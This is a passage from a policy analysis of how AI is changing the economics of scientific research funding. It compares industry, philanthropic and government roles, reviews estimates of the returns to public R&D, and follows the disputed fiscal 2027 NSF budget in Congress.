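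*The American Science Acceleration Project* (Hourihan, 2025), a submission to two US senators, describes industry's focus as "market-driven product R&D" that builds on discoveries and people from universities. Hourihan works for an association of research universities, which depend on federal grants, but long-run spending figures are consistent with this description. According to *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023), the private sector has spent an average of 0.97% of GDP on development since the Second World War and 0.14% on basic research, while the government spent 0.23% on basic research. Kratsios's more recent comparison suggests that companies have since closed much of that gap, though total spending doesn't show which questions they study.

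A company has less reason to pay for things its rivals can use. If it trains a scientist, a competitor may hire them. A company that repeats a published experiment and gets a different answer gains by keeping quiet while others waste money relying on the published result. Ginkgo and similar companies sell automated experiments to outsiders, so an agency can sometimes pay for tests without buying the robots, but a university scientist still needs a grant to pay for them.

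### What philanthropists pay for

The Google.org Impact Challenge: AI for Science, which Google's charitable arm runs with Google DeepMind and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy, is worth $30 million. That is a large sum for a charity, but less than a third of what NSF's cloud laboratories will cost in a single year. The Astera Institute's contribution to the cloud laboratories and the Simons Foundation's effort in mathematics are on a similar scale to the Google.org challenge. Hourihan says philanthropies "cannot operate anywhere near the scale of government or industry", and sees them as most useful for trying out new kinds of institution.

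In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, Dorothy Chou and Zoë Brammer of Google DeepMind propose that governments and philanthropists fund young science companies while they test their ideas, and that investors pay to expand whatever succeeds. A company often needs $5 million to $10 million before it can show that its idea works, and most venture capitalists find that too risky.

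Their main American example is ARPA-E, which has put about $2.9 billion into more than 475 energy projects. Those projects later attracted over $7.6 billion from private investors, or about $2.60 for each public dollar. This doesn't show that the public money caused the private investment, because ARPA-E picks promising projects and investors might have backed some of them anyway. The agency could learn more by checking how much private money narrowly rejected applicants raised.

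A government can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 several governments, the Gates Foundation and others guaranteed $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Chou and Brammer credit this promise with speeding up distribution by five years and saving an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. Taxpayers pay nothing under such a guarantee if no vaccine appears, but they may pay extra for a vaccine that was coming anyway.

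The six candidates for funding differ a good deal in how likely private money is to cover them:

| | Companies | Philanthropists | Where public money probably adds most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven discovery | Often, if the answer sells or brings publicity | Some grants and challenges | Problems with no paying customer |
| Laboratories | Often, for their own use | Small contributions | Shared instruments open to outsiders |
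| Safety tests | Mainly for their own products | Some grants | Independent tests with published results |
| Training | For skills they need now | Fellowships and pilots | Broad scientific training |
| Open data | Seldom | Pilot projects | Collections that need decades of upkeep |
| Replication | Privately, before investing | Seldom | Published checks of influential findings |

These judgements are rough, and cases within the same row can differ widely. For example, a company might pay for a dataset that only its own model can use.

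### The case for smaller public budgets

People who value science can still support cutting public research budgets. AI has made part of research much cheaper, so the public can get as much new knowledge as before for less money. If thinking accounts for 40% of a project's cost and agents do it for almost nothing, an agency could cut its budget by nearly 40% and still fund the same number of projects. Industry also does far more basic research than it used to. Public grants compete with companies for the same scientists and equipment, so some of the money may only push up salaries and prices.

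Waiting may also save money. An analysis that costs $1 million today might cost $100,000 in two years, and the government could spend the difference on hospitals or leave it with taxpayers. This is a good reason to postpone work that agents will soon do better, but not slow measurements, because starting a ten-year study two years late delays the answer by two years.

Lower costs don't by themselves justify a smaller public research budget, because they can also make more projects worth funding. Suppose an agency funds 100 projects at $1 million each because only 100 are worth that much. If AI cuts the cost to $600,000 each, the agency saves $40 million on those projects. But projects worth between $600,000 and $1 million are now worth funding too. If there are more than 66 of them, the agency should spend more than before.

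Nobody has counted such projects, but agencies already turn down many proposals they consider good. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF director, told Congress in 2021 that the agency was funding only half of what it could. By that standard, the agency in the example would have another 100 good projects waiting, and all 200 would cost $120 million at the new price. But an agency director has an obvious reason to say this, and reviewers don't ask whether a project is worth more than the taxes that would pay for it.

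### The case for larger ones

Supporters of larger budgets argue that when AI makes ideas easier to produce, everything needed to test and use them becomes more valuable. If better hypotheses raise the share of successful laboratory tests from 5% to 10%, the same number of tests produces twice as many discoveries, so funding more tests becomes a better investment. Google DeepMind, which sells AI agents for research, calls it a "tragic false economy" to cut science spending because of such agents.

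Its interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but the argument holds only if AI selects better candidates for testing. If AI just produces a longer list of materials that won't form as predicted, the furnaces used to test them don't become more valuable. The argument supports spending more on laboratories, data and checking, rather than giving every existing grant programme more money.

The public may also gain less from private research because companies can keep their results secret. Suppose five drug companies each spend $2 million to learn that the same protein is not a useful drug target, and none of them publishes. Together they have spent $10 million on a result that one public laboratory could have found and published for $2 million. Companies publish a great deal, including many of their AI agents' proofs, but they have the least reason to publish failures and valuable trade secrets.

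Companies that fund research also choose which questions it addresses. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for liver fibrosis. If the patent on such a drug has expired, any manufacturer can sell a cheap copy, so a company that paid for a clinical trial would probably never recover the cost. A government that left drug research to industry would learn little about new uses for old drugs, even if those uses might save many lives.

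Even when the public pays for the data, a company may control the models built on them. Chou and Brammer want governments to build more open datasets like the Protein Data Bank and to let start-ups use them commercially. A reader of their essay objected that the public built that archive over decades, while the financial gains go to Google. The reader fears a cycle in which companies use public data to improve closed models, then spend the profits on lobbying to keep the models closed.

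An open licence gives some protection, because universities and Google's competitors can use the same data, but less if only a few companies can afford to train the best models. An agency could keep its data open to everyone but attach conditions to scarcer help. For example, it could require a company that received free time on a public instrument to publish its results, including failures, within two years.

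### What past research has returned

To estimate how much research is worth to society, Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. The country saves a year of research spending but stays a year behind from then on. The benefit of each dollar of research is therefore (*g*/*r*)/(*x*/*y*). Here *g* is the growth in income that a year of research produces, *x*/*y* is the share of income that the country spends on research, and *r* is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later benefits.

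In the United States, *g* is about 1.8% and *x*/*y* about 2.7%. At a discount rate of 5%, each dollar spent on research returns about $13. Jones and Summers consider why this figure may be too high. It would fall to about $5 if the benefits took 20 years to begin, and to $2.50 if research also caused only half of the growth, with new businesses and learning on the job causing the rest. Other corrections raise the estimate, because GDP misses much of the value of better health and other countries benefit too.

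This calculation gives the average return on every dollar spent, but a government needs to know the return on its next dollar. Clancy adds in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the method combines public and private research, so it can't show whether the return on public research is above or below average.

Fieldhouse and Mertens come closer to what a government needs. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of NSF, NIH, NASA and the departments of Defense and Energy. They used the historical record and statistical controls to try to isolate changes that were largely unexpected and that Congress had not made in response to the economy. They then tracked business productivity (how much firms produce from given amounts of labour and capital) for 15 years after each change.

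When a non-military budget increase raised the government's accumulated research by 1%, productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, though the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Military research had no reliable effect over that period, perhaps because much of it is secret or focused on developing particular products. Part of the gain from non-military increases came indirectly, because state and local governments also built more schools and roads after them. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed that part and estimated an annual return of 140% to 210%.

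Other figures in *The Returns to Government R&D* allow a rough check. The accumulated capital from non-military government research has averaged 3.9% of GDP, and increasing it by 1% directly raises output by about 0.06%. Extra research capital worth 0.039% of GDP therefore adds about 0.06% to output each year, or roughly $1.50 for every dollar. The exact figure depends on the method, and an earlier version of the paper gave a range of 150% to 300%. But even a tenth of the newer estimate would be a good return on public money.

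The study also found that companies slightly increased their own research spending when government budgets rose. This is evidence of additionality, because companies would have cut their spending if public research had simply replaced private research. The result is an average over seven decades, so it doesn't rule out a good deal of waste on particular projects.

### Why future returns may differ

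The data end in 2021, and the benefits take 8 to 15 years to appear, so the estimates mainly reflect money that Congress approved before about 2013. Nearly all of it paid for research by people. After the budget increases, more people earned doctorates in science and engineering and more worked as researchers, some of whom presumably later worked in industry. If those people produced much of the return, a dollar spent on computing might earn much less.

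Companies' new interest in basic research could also lower the return on public money, which is now more likely to duplicate research that companies would do anyway. But agents might help firms find and apply published results sooner. If the benefits started after 5 years instead of 12, they would be worth about 40% more at a discount rate of 5%.

The average returns are also little help in deciding how to divide a budget. Most of the extra money in the non-military increases went to NASA, followed by NIH, and it paid for things as different as spacecraft and university salaries. Nobody has comparable estimates for autonomous laboratories, replication or AI agents. The historical returns are a strong reason not to make deep cuts without better evidence, but a much weaker reason to fund any particular AI programme.

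### The budget for 2027

In April 2026 the White House asked Congress to give NSF less than half as much money in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October, as in 2026. The spending committees in both chambers refused. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* compares the proposals:

| | NSF budget | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | $8.75 billion | |
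| White House request for 2027 | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| House committee | $7.0 billion | −20% |
| Senate committee | $8.83 billion | +1% |

Under the White House request, NSF expects it would fund 7% of proposals, down from 18%. Spending on science education would fall by 54%. Even AI research would get less than NSF had planned to spend on it in 2025, although its $655 million would be about a sixth of the smaller budget. Training and open-ended research would lose heavily, and private donors couldn't make up the difference, because replacing the missing $4.8 billion for one year would take about 160 challenges the size of Google.org's.

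If NSF's spending earned the returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate, one year of this cut would eventually reduce national output by about $7 billion to $10 billion a year. That assumption is very uncertain, because their estimate covers all non-military research and NSF is a small part of it.

The White House wants to spend more on testing AI. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $27 million, up from about $11 million, partly to look for vulnerabilities and national security threats in American and foreign systems. But it would cut the budget of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, by 54%. About two-thirds of that cut comes from removing one-time projects that Congress added in 2026.

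Congress has rejected a similar request before, when its appropriations committees turned down a 57% cut to the National Science Foundation in January 2026 (Widder, *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, 2026). But the agency's budget barely changed between 2006 and 2026 after inflation. The House committee has backed a 17% cut to NASA's science programmes, while the Senate committee proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). The Senate has also proposed an extra $500 million for NIH, which would add about 1% to its budget (AIBS, *Latest Public Policy Report*, 2026).

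In early December 2026 Congress still hadn't settled any of this. The House approved a stopgap law on 1 September that keeps the government running until 11 December (*House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026). In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) considers another stopgap the most likely next step. The White House has reportedly suggested that it run until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at existing funding levels, so NSF would avoid the cut for now but couldn't plan a full year's grants with confidence. Democrats will lead the next Senate, which makes a cut of more than half even less likely.

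An agency can also fail to spend money on time after Congress approves it, as happened with nearly $1 billion in NSF grants. The Senate's draft would require NSF to publish funding opportunities promptly, and it rejects the White House plan to close the agency's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences.

### Scientists' criticism and the administration's reply

The White House expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027 even as it puts $5 billion into AI for science, and critics think this combination neglects the research that AI depends on. Eos, a magazine on Earth and space science, quotes Keivan Stassun, an astrophysicist who sat on NSF's governing board until President Trump dismissed all its members in April. Stassun said Kratsios's plan pursues faster commercial technology "while underinvesting in the fundamental research, expert peer review, and scientific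 workforce" behind it. Neal Lane, a former director of NSF, expects officials to use the plan to justify further cuts.

The critics also object to a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, decide which proposals receive federal money. Kratsios replied at a July congressional hearing that fewer proposals now aim for groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF would continue to make awards on merit, Kovac reports. His first point has some support, because proposals with more AI-written text tend to resemble what agencies funded before. This is an argument for choosing projects differently, but it doesn't explain why agencies should have less to spend. If only 7% of proposals succeeded, applicants might become even more cautious. The September stopgap paused the rule, and AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reports that the pause will end on 11 December unless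 Congress extends it.

The administration's priorities for 2028 are AI, quantum computing, fusion power, a return to the Moon, robotics and semiconductors. Companies already invest heavily in several of these, so there is a serious risk that public money will fund work they would have done anyway. The White House's instruction to favour work that industry is unlikely to do could greatly change what gets funded, even within a single field. In semiconductors, for example, an agency could pay for measurements that every chip manufacturer can use or for part of one manufacturer's next product.
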